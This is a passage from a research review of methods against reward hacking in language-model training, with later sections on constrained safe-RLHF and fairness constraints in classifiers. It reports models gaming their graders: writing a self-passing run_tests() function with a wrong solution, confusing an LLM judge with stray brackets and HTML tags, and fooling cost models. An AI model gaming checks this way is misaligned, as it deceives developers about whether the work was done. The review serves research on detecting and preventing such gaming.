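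(0.53 − 63 × 0.47) / 64 = −0.45

More generally, the average push on an answer is u − V, where u is the share of prompts that accept the answer and V is the model's pass rate. V rises during training, so an answer accepted on 60% of prompts becomes more likely at first, then less likely once the model passes more than 60% of the time.

This sum omits the weights that prompts have in the real model, where each prompt counts in proportion to how often the model gives the answer there and how strongly updates on one prompt carry over to another. When Li and colleagues compared predictions with the exact influence of other prompts, the simple formula got the direction right for 53% of individual prompts, barely better than chance. A version with measured weights got 70% right. Other cross-prompt effects, which neither formula includes, were about as large.

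The evidence that shared weights are responsible is much stronger. When Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the same transformer and trained the copies separately, gaming was no longer linked to how many prompts accepted the same wrong answer. Even when all 64 did, the gaming fraction fell by 0.09 and accuracy reached 0.959.

Some verifier errors are therefore far more harmful than others. In a further test, the verifier accepted two wrong answers for every prompt, one shared by all the prompts and one specific to that prompt. Li and colleagues then repaired the verifier so that it rejected either the shared answer on all 64 prompts or the 64 individual answers. Accuracy reached 0.987 after the first repair and 0.909 after the second, and the gap widened to 38 points at the higher learning rate. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in all these cases, so the problem would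 not have shown up in the training curve.

### What the penalty preserved

Li and colleagues then added a KL penalty to the condition in which each wrong answer is accepted on one prompt. Without the penalty, training had nearly eliminated the gaming. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 brought the gaming fraction back to its starting level and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

The hardest prompt shows how this happens. In the supervised data, the accepted wrong answer appeared about 4% of the time and the correct answer about 1%. At β = 0.3, the closed form multiplies the weight of both by 28, so after normalization the optimal policy gives the accepted wrong answer 48% of the time and the correct answer 12%. Ordinary training could reverse this ratio because the other 63 prompts all discouraged the wrong answer, but the penalty pulls the model back to about 4 to 1.

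A penalty should help where training would otherwise amplify gaming, as in the GRPO runs. The sweep didn't cover those runs and instead used the lower learning rate, at which gaming hardly changed on average even when all prompts shared the wrong answer.

Anyone who runs such a sweep also has to decide how to average, because the pooled gaming fraction can shift even when no prompt's own fraction changes. Li and colleagues show that as β approaches zero, the shift at the optimum approaches

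−Cov(a, ρ) / E[a]

where a is a prompt's pass rate under the reference model and ρ is its gaming fraction. The shift is positive if the model games most on the prompts it rarely passes. A study that lowered β and reported only the pooled fraction would seem to find that weaker penalties cause gaming, even if training had only made the model pass more of its hard prompts.

### A penalty on a different set of prompts

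The KL penalties discussed so far compare the policy with the reference model on the training prompts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare them on other prompts. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer can put before the user's message to change the model's behavior. Without one, a chat model adopts a default persona, usually a helpful assistant. Zhao and colleagues argue that this persona also influences behavior when a system prompt is present, so habits that alter the persona tend to spread to those settings.

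The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems, with a grader that had a known flaw. Each problem states that the function run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model writes this function itself, the grader accepts it as long as it runs without an error, so an empty test earns as much reward as a correct solution. All training used a system prompt that describes an expert Python programmer.

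The two penalties are:

- Ordinary: KL( π(·|programmer, x) ‖ π_ref(·|programmer, x) )
- Persona-preserving: KL( π(·|no system prompt, x) ‖ π_ref(·|no system prompt, x) )

In both penalties, π_ref is the model before training. The ordinary penalty applies to the same outputs that earn the reward. The persona-preserving penalty applies to additional outputs that the policy generates without a system prompt and that earn no reward. Each penalty had a weight of 0.05.

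Zhao and colleagues tested the models under four system prompt conditions, including no prompt and a prompt that forbids reward hacking. They counted an output as gaming if it contained a self-passing test and an incorrect solution.

| Training | Average accuracy | Gaming rate, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 44.0% | 42–55% |
| GRPO with the ordinary penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
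| GRPO with the persona-preserving penalty | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

The ordinary penalty stopped the gaming mostly by keeping the model from learning. It preserved less than a fifth of the accuracy gain, while the persona-preserving penalty preserved all of it. These accuracy differences are only a few points, though, and some settings varied by five or six points between runs. The difference in gaming between penalized and unpenalized training is far too large to be noise.

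The comparison between the two penalties is less reliable, because Zhao and colleagues report only one weight for the ordinary penalty. They tried four weights for their own, from 0.01 to 1. Even the smallest kept gaming at or below 0.7% under the four test prompts, and larger weights mainly reduced accuracy. A smaller weight on the ordinary penalty might also have allowed more learning without gaming.

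It isn't obvious why a penalty on outputs without a system prompt should prevent gaming under the programmer prompt. In a supervised experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a penalty that preserved the default persona didn't reduce gaming under the prompt used in training, though it did under other prompts. They trained the same model on examples of gaming, all with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Without the penalty, the model gamed about 69% of the time under that prompt and about as often under others. With the penalty, it gamed 74% of the time under the training prompt and 11% under others.

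In reinforcement learning, the model must find an exploit by chance before the reward can reinforce it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that preserving the default persona makes this less likely in every context. If they are right, the protection depends on the exploit being rare at the start. In one test, a system prompt described and permitted the exploit, and the model trained with the smallest weight gamed the reward 7.6% of the time.

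### Controlling the direction of change

A KL penalty restrains good and bad changes alike. Several recent methods try to tell the two apart.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tests gradient regularization, which penalizes the squared length of the reward's gradient. When the gradient is long, a small change in the weights would change the average reward a lot. Ackermann and colleagues argue that gaming often occurs at such sharp peaks in the reward. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer a high score because of odd formatting. The method estimates the effect of the penalty by computing the gradient twice, at the current weights and at slightly shifted ones, and steers training toward flatter regions of the reward.

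The paper's proof links flatness to an accurate reward model, but it assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise and a true reward that changes smoothly. Text has no obvious equivalent of either. The paper also acknowledges that the method could favor a flat region where the reward is wrong.

The table gives results for three kinds of reward, all with Qwen 2.5 models. The first column is the win rate against reference answers on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The other two columns are accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems.

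| | Reward model, 3B | LLM judge, 1.5B | Rule-based reward, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 3.0% |
| No regularization | 44.2% | 1.9% | 52.1% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% | 44.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 67.8% | 56.2% |

These are among the best results for an ordinary KL penalty. With the language-model judge, the penalty turned a collapse into a clear improvement. In the smaller model's unregularized runs, the policy had learned to confuse the judge with unnecessary brackets and HTML tags. But the same kind of penalty lowered performance by eight points with the rule-based reward, which is much harder to game.

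Ackermann and colleagues also studied reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but replace the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. In the closed-form solution, each round multiplies an output's weight by exp(r/β), so the optimum after i rounds is the same as after one round with a penalty of β/i. If only the optimum mattered, a designer could lower β instead of using resets.

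In Reddit summarization, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with resets beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, as scored by the gold model. It reached 62.2% with a fixed reference model, and no value of β matched the result with resets. Late in each round, the gradient shrank and the proxy reward model became more accurate on the policy's outputs, which fits the flatness account. But resets made practically no difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

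Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO, works on each output's advantage. The sign of the advantage decides whether training reinforces the output, so a reward model does the most damage when it gets the sign wrong. Reward models typically compute a score as w · h + b, where h is a vector of features that a neural network extracts from the text. The smallest change in w that would flip the sign of output j's advantage is

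Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

where h̄ is the average of h over the group. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, so outputs with fragile signs count for less. For example, two outputs might both have an advantage of 0.5, with features at a distance of 1 and 5 from the group's average. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first output keeps 60% of its advantage. The second gets a factor of −1, so training now makes it less likely.

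On the Reddit task, the method raised the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate from 21% to 60%. Most larger models improved much less, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not improve. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its gold-model win rate, which a developer would not normally know.

They also tested whether SignCert-PO merely has the effect of stopping training sooner. Without it, the Pythia model's gold score peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats and then fell. With it, the final gold score was higher than that peak, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would not have done as well. SignCert-PO still needs a strong enough KL penalty, because at β = 0.001 the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. At β = 0.005 and 0.01, adding SignCert-PO gave a higher gold score than the penalty alone.

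In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict the direction of updates more directly. They first train a model for a few supervised steps on clean data and find the main directions in which its weights move. During reinforcement learning, they discard the part of each gradient that lies outside those directions.

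A preliminary study trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a planted loophole, under a weak KL penalty of 0.001. The table shows the true reward, measured with the loophole removed.

| | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| With gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| With updates limited to five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

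Gradient regularization only delayed the collapse here, perhaps because a planted loophole can be a broad, reliable source of reward, with no sharp peak to avoid. Limiting the directions delayed the gaming for much longer. Ordinary training exploited the loophole heavily within about 50 steps, while training with five trusted directions had not done so by step 200, and training with only one had not done so by step 400. But limiting the directions requires clean training data, and it could block useful skills that the data doesn't teach.

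### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the rewards differ. At the optimum, a stronger KL penalty increases the ratio of honest to gamed answers only if gamed answers score higher, which can happen with a learned judge but not with a pass-or-fail verifier. This would explain why the penalty helped so much in Ackermann and colleagues' judge experiment, but Liu and colleagues also used a learned judge and found no benefit. One difference is that Ackermann and colleagues' judge had the correct answer to each problem, so an honest solution could also earn a top score. Liu and colleagues' judges rated open-ended writing, which leaves more room for a trick to outscore an honest attempt.

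The effect of the KL penalty also depends on whether the reference model already games the reward. Staying close to the reference model was safe in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, where that model never gamed before training. Li and colleagues used a reference model that already gamed on some prompts, and staying close to it preserved that behavior.

The penalty's strength is hard to compare across studies because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward and the length of training. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, β = 0.05 prevented gaming, but in Liu and colleagues', even 0.1 was too little. The closed form suggests that Zhao and colleagues' smaller penalty would eventually have failed too. When rewards take only two values, GRPO's scaling puts them at least two standard deviations apart, so at the optimum β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of a passing answer by at least e⁴⁰. On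 problems the model can't solve, the optimal policy would game nearly every time unless the exploit's initial probability was below about 10⁻¹⁷. The penalty more likely slowed training so much that the model did not find the exploit within 200 updates, whereas Liu and colleagues' runs lasted up to 1,200 steps.

Baseline results vary just as much between papers. With an ordinary KL penalty, the one-billion-parameter Pythia model reached a 62% win rate on the Reddit task in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments but 21% in Ono and colleagues' experiments, although both used the same gold model. Differences in the proxy reward model and training length may explain part of the gap, but a new method can look far better than a KL penalty if the penalty is poorly tuned.

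The choice of anchor may matter more than the weight of the penalty. Resets let the policy move far from where it started, and the persona-preserving penalty lets it change under the training prompt as long as its default behavior stays the same. In at least some settings, both produced better models than a fixed anchor on the training prompts. But nobody has yet ruled out that the persona-preserving penalty has the same effect as stopping training early, which is what Gao, Schulman and Hilton found for ordinary KL penalties. Zhao and colleagues compare only final models, and an earlier checkpoint of the unpenalized run, saved before the model learned the exploit, might have been just as accurate and honest.

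## Experiments that cap the average harm

Researchers have tried to limit the specific behavior they want to prevent, rather than relying on a KL penalty alone. Most of this work concerns harmful answers, which can earn a high reward because a complete reply to a dangerous question scores well on helpfulness. These experiments therefore show how well an aggregate constraint works when the behavior it limits is rewarded.

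### Safe RLHF and its multiplier

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators which of two answers was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. The annotators also labeled each answer safe or unsafe. The researchers trained a reward model r on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model c on the harm judgments and safety labels. The cost model should score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below.

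Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered that too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximize E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

Training then gives each answer a score of r − λc, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier that sets the price of harm. In its simplest form, the update after each batch is

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (average cost − d))

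Suppose the cap d is 0, the step size α is 0.1 and λ starts at 0.5. A dangerous question has two likely answers. Detailed instructions have a reward of 5 and a cost of 3, and a refusal has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1.

| | λ | Score of instructions | Score of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| After a batch with average cost +4 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| After a batch with average cost −2.5 | 0.65 | 3.05 | 2.65 |

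The first batch exceeds the cap, so the penalty on harm rises and training starts to favor the refusal. The second batch meets the cap, so the penalty falls and training favors the instructions again.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the optimum when the objective also includes a KL penalty. The optimum is the familiar tilted formula with r − λc in place of the reward. Because λ is the same for every prompt, a cap on average harm penalizes harm at the same rate on all prompts, as pooled counting does for gaming.

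By the same formula, a fixed penalty weight equal to the final λ would have the same optimum. But Dai and colleagues found that all seven fixed weights they tried, from 0.01 to 100, balanced helpfulness and harmlessness less well than the adaptive one. Perhaps the best weight lay between the ones they tried, or perhaps changing the weight during training helped.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, for three rounds. Human annotators judged 53.08% of its answers harmful before training and 2.45% afterward. The improvement can't be attributed to the cap alone, because the researchers also retrained the reward and cost models in each round and, from the second round, added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the previous model.

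### Very safe answers pay for unsafe ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo et al., 2024) identifies "safety compensation" as the main weakness of an average cap. In the paper's example, one answer has a cost of −10 (safe) and another +5 (unsafe). The average is −2.5, so the model meets a cap of zero even though half of its answers are unsafe. With these two costs, up to two-thirds of the answers could be unsafe and the model would still meet the cap.

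A cap on the average cost gives the same credit for lowering a refusal's cost from −5 to −10 as for lowering a harmful answer's cost from +5 to 0. A cap on the share of harmful answers would give no extra credit for making a safe answer safer. The average-cost cap therefore has a worse problem than the one all pooled rates share, which is that low rates in some subgroups can offset high rates in others.

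Peng and colleagues' alternative, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces the cost with max(c, 0), so safe answers count as zero. For the costs −10 and +5, the average becomes +2.5 instead of −2.5. With α = 0.1, λ would rise by 0.25, whereas Safe RLHF would lower it by 0.25. RePO's λ never falls, though it has an upper limit. The policy update trains safe answers on helpfulness alone and applies the penalty only to unsafe ones.

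RePO's stated goal is zero unsafe answers on every prompt. No ordinary language model can meet that goal exactly, because such models give nearly every text some probability. In practice, RePO penalizes an average too, but one in which safe answers can't offset unsafe ones.

To test for compensation, Peng and colleagues chose three sets of training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average harm score was above, near or below the cap. They ran each method five times per set. On the set where Alpaca-7B already met the cap, nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and Safe RLHF did not make it any safer. Near the end of training, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO.

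The table shows their results on test prompts. The first two columns use the cost model from training. The last column uses GPT-4o as a judge, mostly on different prompts.

| | Average cost | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B before training | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
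| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF has an average cost far below the cap of zero, yet nearly a quarter of its answers are unsafe. This is a clear case of compensation, where low-cost answers offset unsafe ones in the average. RePO also made the models slightly more helpful, while Safe RLHF made them slightly less helpful.

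The two methods were not compared under matched training conditions. For Alpaca, Peng and colleagues used the model Dai and colleagues had released. They trained both Llama models themselves, but used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO. The difference in unsafe answers is large enough that I expect some of it would remain in a matched comparison.

### What the later methods fix

Several later methods strengthen the cap, but some deal only with errors in estimating the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents HC-RLHF, which adds a safety margin to the average harm score during training. It then tests the finished model on held-out prompts and returns no model unless an upper confidence bound on the average harm score meets the cap.

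A model whose answers receive costs of −10 and +5 equally often would pass this test easily. With 4,000 test prompts and 90% confidence, the bound is −2.5 + 1.28 × 7.5/√4000, or about −2.35. The test accounts for statistical uncertainty in the average but still lets low-cost answers offset high-cost ones. The margin used in training grows with the spread of costs, which may discourage such mixtures somewhat.

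In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the cap. Thirty trials without a failure are just enough to rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence. In one run at each of five caps, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The guarantee assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty on the amount by which average cost exceeds the cap, max(E[c] − d, 0). Safe answers can still offset unsafe ones because this method averages all costs first, whereas RePO removes negative costs before averaging. Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty keeps the optimal policy's average cost within a chosen margin of the cap, and they state that the constraint holds only in expectation.

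Their cost model limits how much harmless answers can offset harmful ones, because its scores run from 0 to 1. If the average is at most 0.05, no more than 10% of answers can score above 0.5, though those answers could all be responses to the same kind of prompt.

Proofs for changing multipliers often cover the average of the policies during training, which adds a second average to the one in the cap. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves convergence for the final policy instead. This result concerns the training algorithm and doesn't change what the cap permits.

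*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. Ideally, the trained model would exceed any given cost level no more often than the reference model does. This would prevent the trained model from offsetting worse harmful answers with safer harmless ones.

The constraint used in training is weaker. It sorts both models' costs and averages the gaps between them, counting a gap as zero wherever the trained model's cost is higher. This average must reach a target, which was 10 in the experiments. Suppose the reference model's costs are −5 and +5 equally often, and the trained model's are −30 and +10. The lower half improves by 25 and the upper half gets worse, which counts as zero. The average gap is therefore 12.5, and the model passes even though its harmful answers have become more harmful. The paper states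 that its guarantee requires the gaps where the trained model's cost is higher to vanish, and reports that they typically approach zero by the end of training.

RAD can also give more weight to the highest costs. A version that counts only the worst half of the costs would reject the model in this example, so this weighting addresses the problem of low costs offsetting high ones. But because RAD pools costs across prompts, even full control of the cost distribution doesn't determine which prompts receive the harmful answers.

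The experiments with Qwen2.5-3B fit this analysis. According to the cost model, 93% of answers were safe with Safe RLHF, 92% with unweighted RAD and 97% with a version of RAD that counts only the highest costs. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts absent from training, GPT-4o-mini judged this version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29% of prompts and more harmful on 25%, with ties on the rest. These rates varied by several points between runs, so the independent judge's ratings are little evidence of an advantage.

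### Capping the gaming itself

The same techniques can limit gaming directly. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to do this for rewards that combine several components. Each component has a proxy point, the score beyond which further increases lower the true quality. The method aims to bring each component to its proxy point and hold it there.

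GPT-2 was trained to continue everyday conversations using a reward with two components. One measured word overlap with a human reply, and the other checked whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of text-quality metrics stood in for the true reward. When GPT-2 was trained on either component alone, this average rose and then fell. Because the components are correlated, the pair of component scores that gave the highest average differed from the scores at which the average peaked when each component was used alone.

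One variant stops rewarding a component once it reaches its proxy point, but training on the other component can still push it higher. Another requires the component's score to equal its proxy point, so its multiplier can turn negative and push the score back down. Moskovitz and colleagues report that the constraints improved evaluation performance. However, finding the right point requires some access to the true reward, as it does with early stopping, and the constraints apply only to averages.

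The multipliers can also react too slowly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method and found that its way of limiting the multipliers kept them high for too long after the model had met the constraints, so the paper used simple clipping instead.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) caps the estimated gaming score mentioned earlier. The method first trains a network to distinguish a model's answers after RLHF from its answers before, which yields an approximation of the reward that RLHF taught the model to pursue. A second network splits this reward into features, such as padding or stock refusals. The gaming component consists of the features that contribute unusually much to the reward on 100 to 500 labeled examples of gaming. Further training maximizes the rest of the reward while holding the average gaming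 component to about 10–20% of its original level.

Each flagged feature can only increase the gaming component, so a very honest answer can't offset gaming in other answers the way a very safe answer can offset harmful ones in Safe RLHF. The cap still applies to the average across prompts, though.

The table compares the cap with simpler treatments. The true reward comes from a model that training didn't use, and the refusal rates come from a separate experiment on excessive caution.

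| | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| Gaming component removed from reward | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Fixed penalty on gaming component | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Cap on average gaming component | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |

The cap did about as well as a fixed penalty on each answer, as one would expect if a cap only sets the size of that penalty. Its practical advantage is that nobody has to choose the penalty by hand. Most of the benefit seems to come from identifying the right features.

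### When training games the cost model

Like a penalty based on a gaming detector, the λc term rewards answers that fool the cost model. If a model finds no honest way to meet the cap, λ keeps rising, and so does the reward for fooling the cost model. Scores without a lower limit add another risk. If 1% of answers scored −500, the other 99% could average +5 and the overall average would still meet a cap of zero.

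Cost models have flaws that a policy could exploit. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords. For example, it rated a refusal to help steal government data as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained words like "dangerous" and "unethical". They also report that it can rate harmful answers without such keywords as safe. These tests used fixed answers, so they don't show that a policy learns to exploit the flaw during training.

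Many experiments that report success use the same model for training and grading, so they can't establish whether the constraint prevents reward gaming. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), which maximizes safety subject to a minimum average helpfulness, reduced the estimated violation of that minimum from 0.2394 to 0.0006, but learned reward models supplied the scores.

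Peng and colleagues' results allow a rough check for gaming of the cost model. Before training, the share of answers rated unsafe was about 20 percentage points higher under GPT-4o than under the cost model. After Safe RLHF, the gap was 39 points for Alpaca and 31 for Llama. Gaming the cost model would widen this gap, but it could also have grown because the training carried over poorly to the prompts in the GPT-4o evaluation, which were mostly different. After RePO, which used the same cost model, the gap was only 24 points for Alpaca and 23 for Llama.

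The evidence for IR³ is more direct. Its estimate ranks a gamed answer above an honest one 86–91% of the time, so evasion is possible. But the separate true reward rose under the cap, so evasion can't have been the main effect in that experiment. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs examples of gaming in advance, which limits its use against unanticipated tricks.

Dai and colleagues' human ratings are the best evidence that a capped model can become safer by a standard outside the training loop. Annotators also labeled new answers in every round, so the cost model could be updated as the policy changed. The cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two, after the researchers began adding adversarial prompts.

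## Parity and calibration imposed on trained models

Parity and calibration constraints limit how quantities relate to each other, such as the error rates of different groups or a model's confidence and its accuracy, whereas a cap on average harm limits a single rate. Most of the parity experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and use classifiers that sort applicants, students or photographs. We can compare them with the four outcomes described earlier if we substitute unequal treatment for gaming and accuracy for the true reward.

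### What ordinary fairness training leaves behind

The gerrymandering example showed that a classifier can satisfy parity on race and on gender while treating every combination of the two unequally. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested whether this happens when nobody intends it. They trained linear classifiers on four datasets covering violent crime in US communities, law students' bar exam results, school students' grades and adults' incomes. One method equalized false positive rates on each protected attribute separately. The other used the game between a learner and an auditor to equalize them across a large family of subgroups. They then looked for the subgroup with the largest violation, again defined as the gap in its rate multiplied by its size, here counting only members whose true label is negative.

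On three of the four datasets, the single-attribute method left much larger subgroup violations than the subgroup method did for a similar loss of accuracy. On the law school data, the two did about equally well.

On every dataset except the school students' grades, tightening the single-attribute constraint also reduced the subgroup violations, though by less, so most of this isn't displacement. The result is much milder than the worst case in the gerrymandering example. On the grades data, the subgroup violations showed no consistent relation to the single-attribute ones, so some displacement is possible there. The single-attribute method never got the subgroup violation below 0.002, and getting that far added over three percentage points of error. The subgroup method reached zero while adding two points of error.

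Removing the violations reduced accuracy more on the crime data, where the error rate rose from 12% to 16% as the largest violation fell from 0.026 to below 0.005. For a subgroup that makes up 10% of the population, this means the gap shrank from 26 percentage points to less than 5. Always guessing the more common label gives an error rate of 30%, so the classifier's advantage over guessing fell from 18 percentage points to 14.

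Displacement did appear during training. Kearns and colleagues measured 400 subgroups of communities, defined by their shares of white and black residents. At first, the classifier wrongly predicted high crime too often in mostly white communities. By the seventh round, it was doing so in mostly black ones, and by the thirteenth it had switched back. The swings then shrank, and after 1,301 rounds the largest violation was below 0.0028, about a tenth of its starting value. This audit checked a grid of subgroups directly instead of relying on the auditor's heuristic search, but the result still depends on the data because all the measurements come from the same cases the classifiers trained on.

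### Holding a ratio across all outputs

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) imposed a constraint much closer to the target proportions discussed earlier. Their model labels photographs with an activity and the person performing it. In the training data, a man was the cook in 33% of the cooking photos, but the trained model predicted a man in only 16%. This kind of exaggeration is called bias amplification.

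The remedy adjusts the predictions for a whole test set together, after training. For each of 212 activities, the predicted share of men must fall within five percentage points of their share in the training data. Each activity has its own multiplier, much like λ in Safe RLHF. The multiplier shifts the model's relative scores for "man" and "woman" by the same amount in every photo, and the algorithm adjusts it for up to 100 iterations.

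The table gives the results on test photos. The second task was to label 66 kinds of objects, with gender taken from the photos' captions. Amplification is in percentage points, and performance is scored with each task's standard measure.

| | Constraints violated | Average amplification | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, before | 149 | 4.2 | 24.14% |
| Activities, after | 102 | 2.5 | 24.01% |
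| Objects, before | 38 | 4.0 | 45.40% |
| Objects, after | 16 | 2.1 | 45.38% |

The reduction is real but incomplete, since nearly half of the activities still missed their targets. For cooking, the share of men rose from 16% to 20%, short of the 28% that would have met the target.

Shifting every photo's score by the same amount changes the labels the model was least sure of, regardless of who is in the picture. A correct total therefore doesn't imply correct individual labels. Since performance hardly changed, the new labels were probably right about as often as the ones they replaced.

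The constraint also covers only the label that the model finally picks. A model that gives "woman" a probability of 60% in each of 100 cooking photos will pick "woman" all 100 times. Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, found that picking the most likely label caused only part of the amplification. On the same activity task, the model's probabilities violated 109 constraints, compared with 173 for its top predictions. The average amplification was 3.2 points in the probabilities and 9.7 in the top predictions.

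Jia and colleagues then corrected the probabilities by exponential tilting, the same form of adjustment that holds a language model to a target rate. Only five violations remained, and the average amplification practically disappeared. In the top predictions, however, amplification fell only from 9.7 points to 6.7. Correcting one statistic almost perfectly thus left about 70% of the problem in another statistic of the same model.

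They didn't measure the probabilities after applying Zhao and colleagues' correction. But that correction adjusts scores at prediction time without changing the model's weights, so any skew in the model's own probabilities would remain. Language models have a similar weakness, because a behavior's rate set in training under ordinary sampling can change a lot if the developer deploys the model at a low temperature, which favors the most likely words.

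### Parity through proxies

Many fairness methods use the protected attribute during training but hide it from the finished classifier. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show that such a classifier may rely on a correlated trait instead. They simulated 2,000 job applicants. The women had five years of experience on average and the men eleven, and past employers had hired on experience alone. After training for parity, the classifier hired women at 105% of the men's rate by favoring long hair, which was more common among the simulated women. Several short-haired women with over 12 years of experience lost jobs they would previously have got, while some long-haired men with less experience gained jobs.

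This is displacement to other cases. The gap between the groups closed, partly at the expense of some of the best-qualified women.

The effect was smaller on real applications to a master's program in computer science. Admission rates for men and women were nearly equal, so Lipton and colleagues created a bias by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other information about applicants predicted gender only a little better than chance. The parity method raised women's admission rate from 71.4% to 77.6% of the men's, the highest ratio it could reach. It also changed 43 admissions to rejections, including those of five women who resembled the male applicants in other respects.

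Lipton and colleagues prove that the most accurate way to reach any pair of acceptance rates is to use the protected attribute openly, with a separate threshold for each group. For each method on five public datasets, the table shows the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's, with the thresholds set to match the parity method's accuracy.

| Prediction | No constraint | Attribute hidden | Separate thresholds |
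|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Marketing response | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit default | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee departure | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer departure | 49% | 84% | 100% |

On two datasets, hiding the attribute made parity slightly worse, and on the credit data accuracy also dropped from 82% to 74%. Lipton and colleagues blame approximations in the method they tested. Their theorem applies fairly directly to training on prompts. If a designer can tell which prompts are hard, giving those prompts their own target is safer than making the model infer difficulty from features that correlate with it.

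Larger networks are better at such inference. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) found that deep networks trained to give groups equal approval rates often infer a person's race or gender internally. The stronger the constraint, the more accurately the researchers could recover the attribute from the network's internal state. They could also rebuild an accurate, unconstrained classifier by combining the constrained one with a predictor of the attribute. Training had apparently kept the old decision rule and added a correction for each group.

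Whether this is a failure depends on the constraint's purpose. If the goal was equal approval rates, the reduction is real. If the goal was to keep race from affecting the decision, the unequal treatment has moved into a form that the approval rate doesn't measure. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call this procedural bias. In their hypothetical example, two applicants who differ only in their protected group both get a loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one of them.

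### Leveling down

If a classifier is 95% accurate for one group and 85% for another, lowering both to 80% closes the ten-point gap but leaves both groups worse off. Philosophers and lawyers use the term "leveling down" for achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, compared several common fairness methods on CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, where the task is to recognize features such as eyeglasses equally well for men and women. Every method lowered accuracy for both groups, including the group for which the model was already less accurate. The methods suppressed learning, and researchers who reported only the gap and the overall accuracy would have mistaken this for a successful trade-off.

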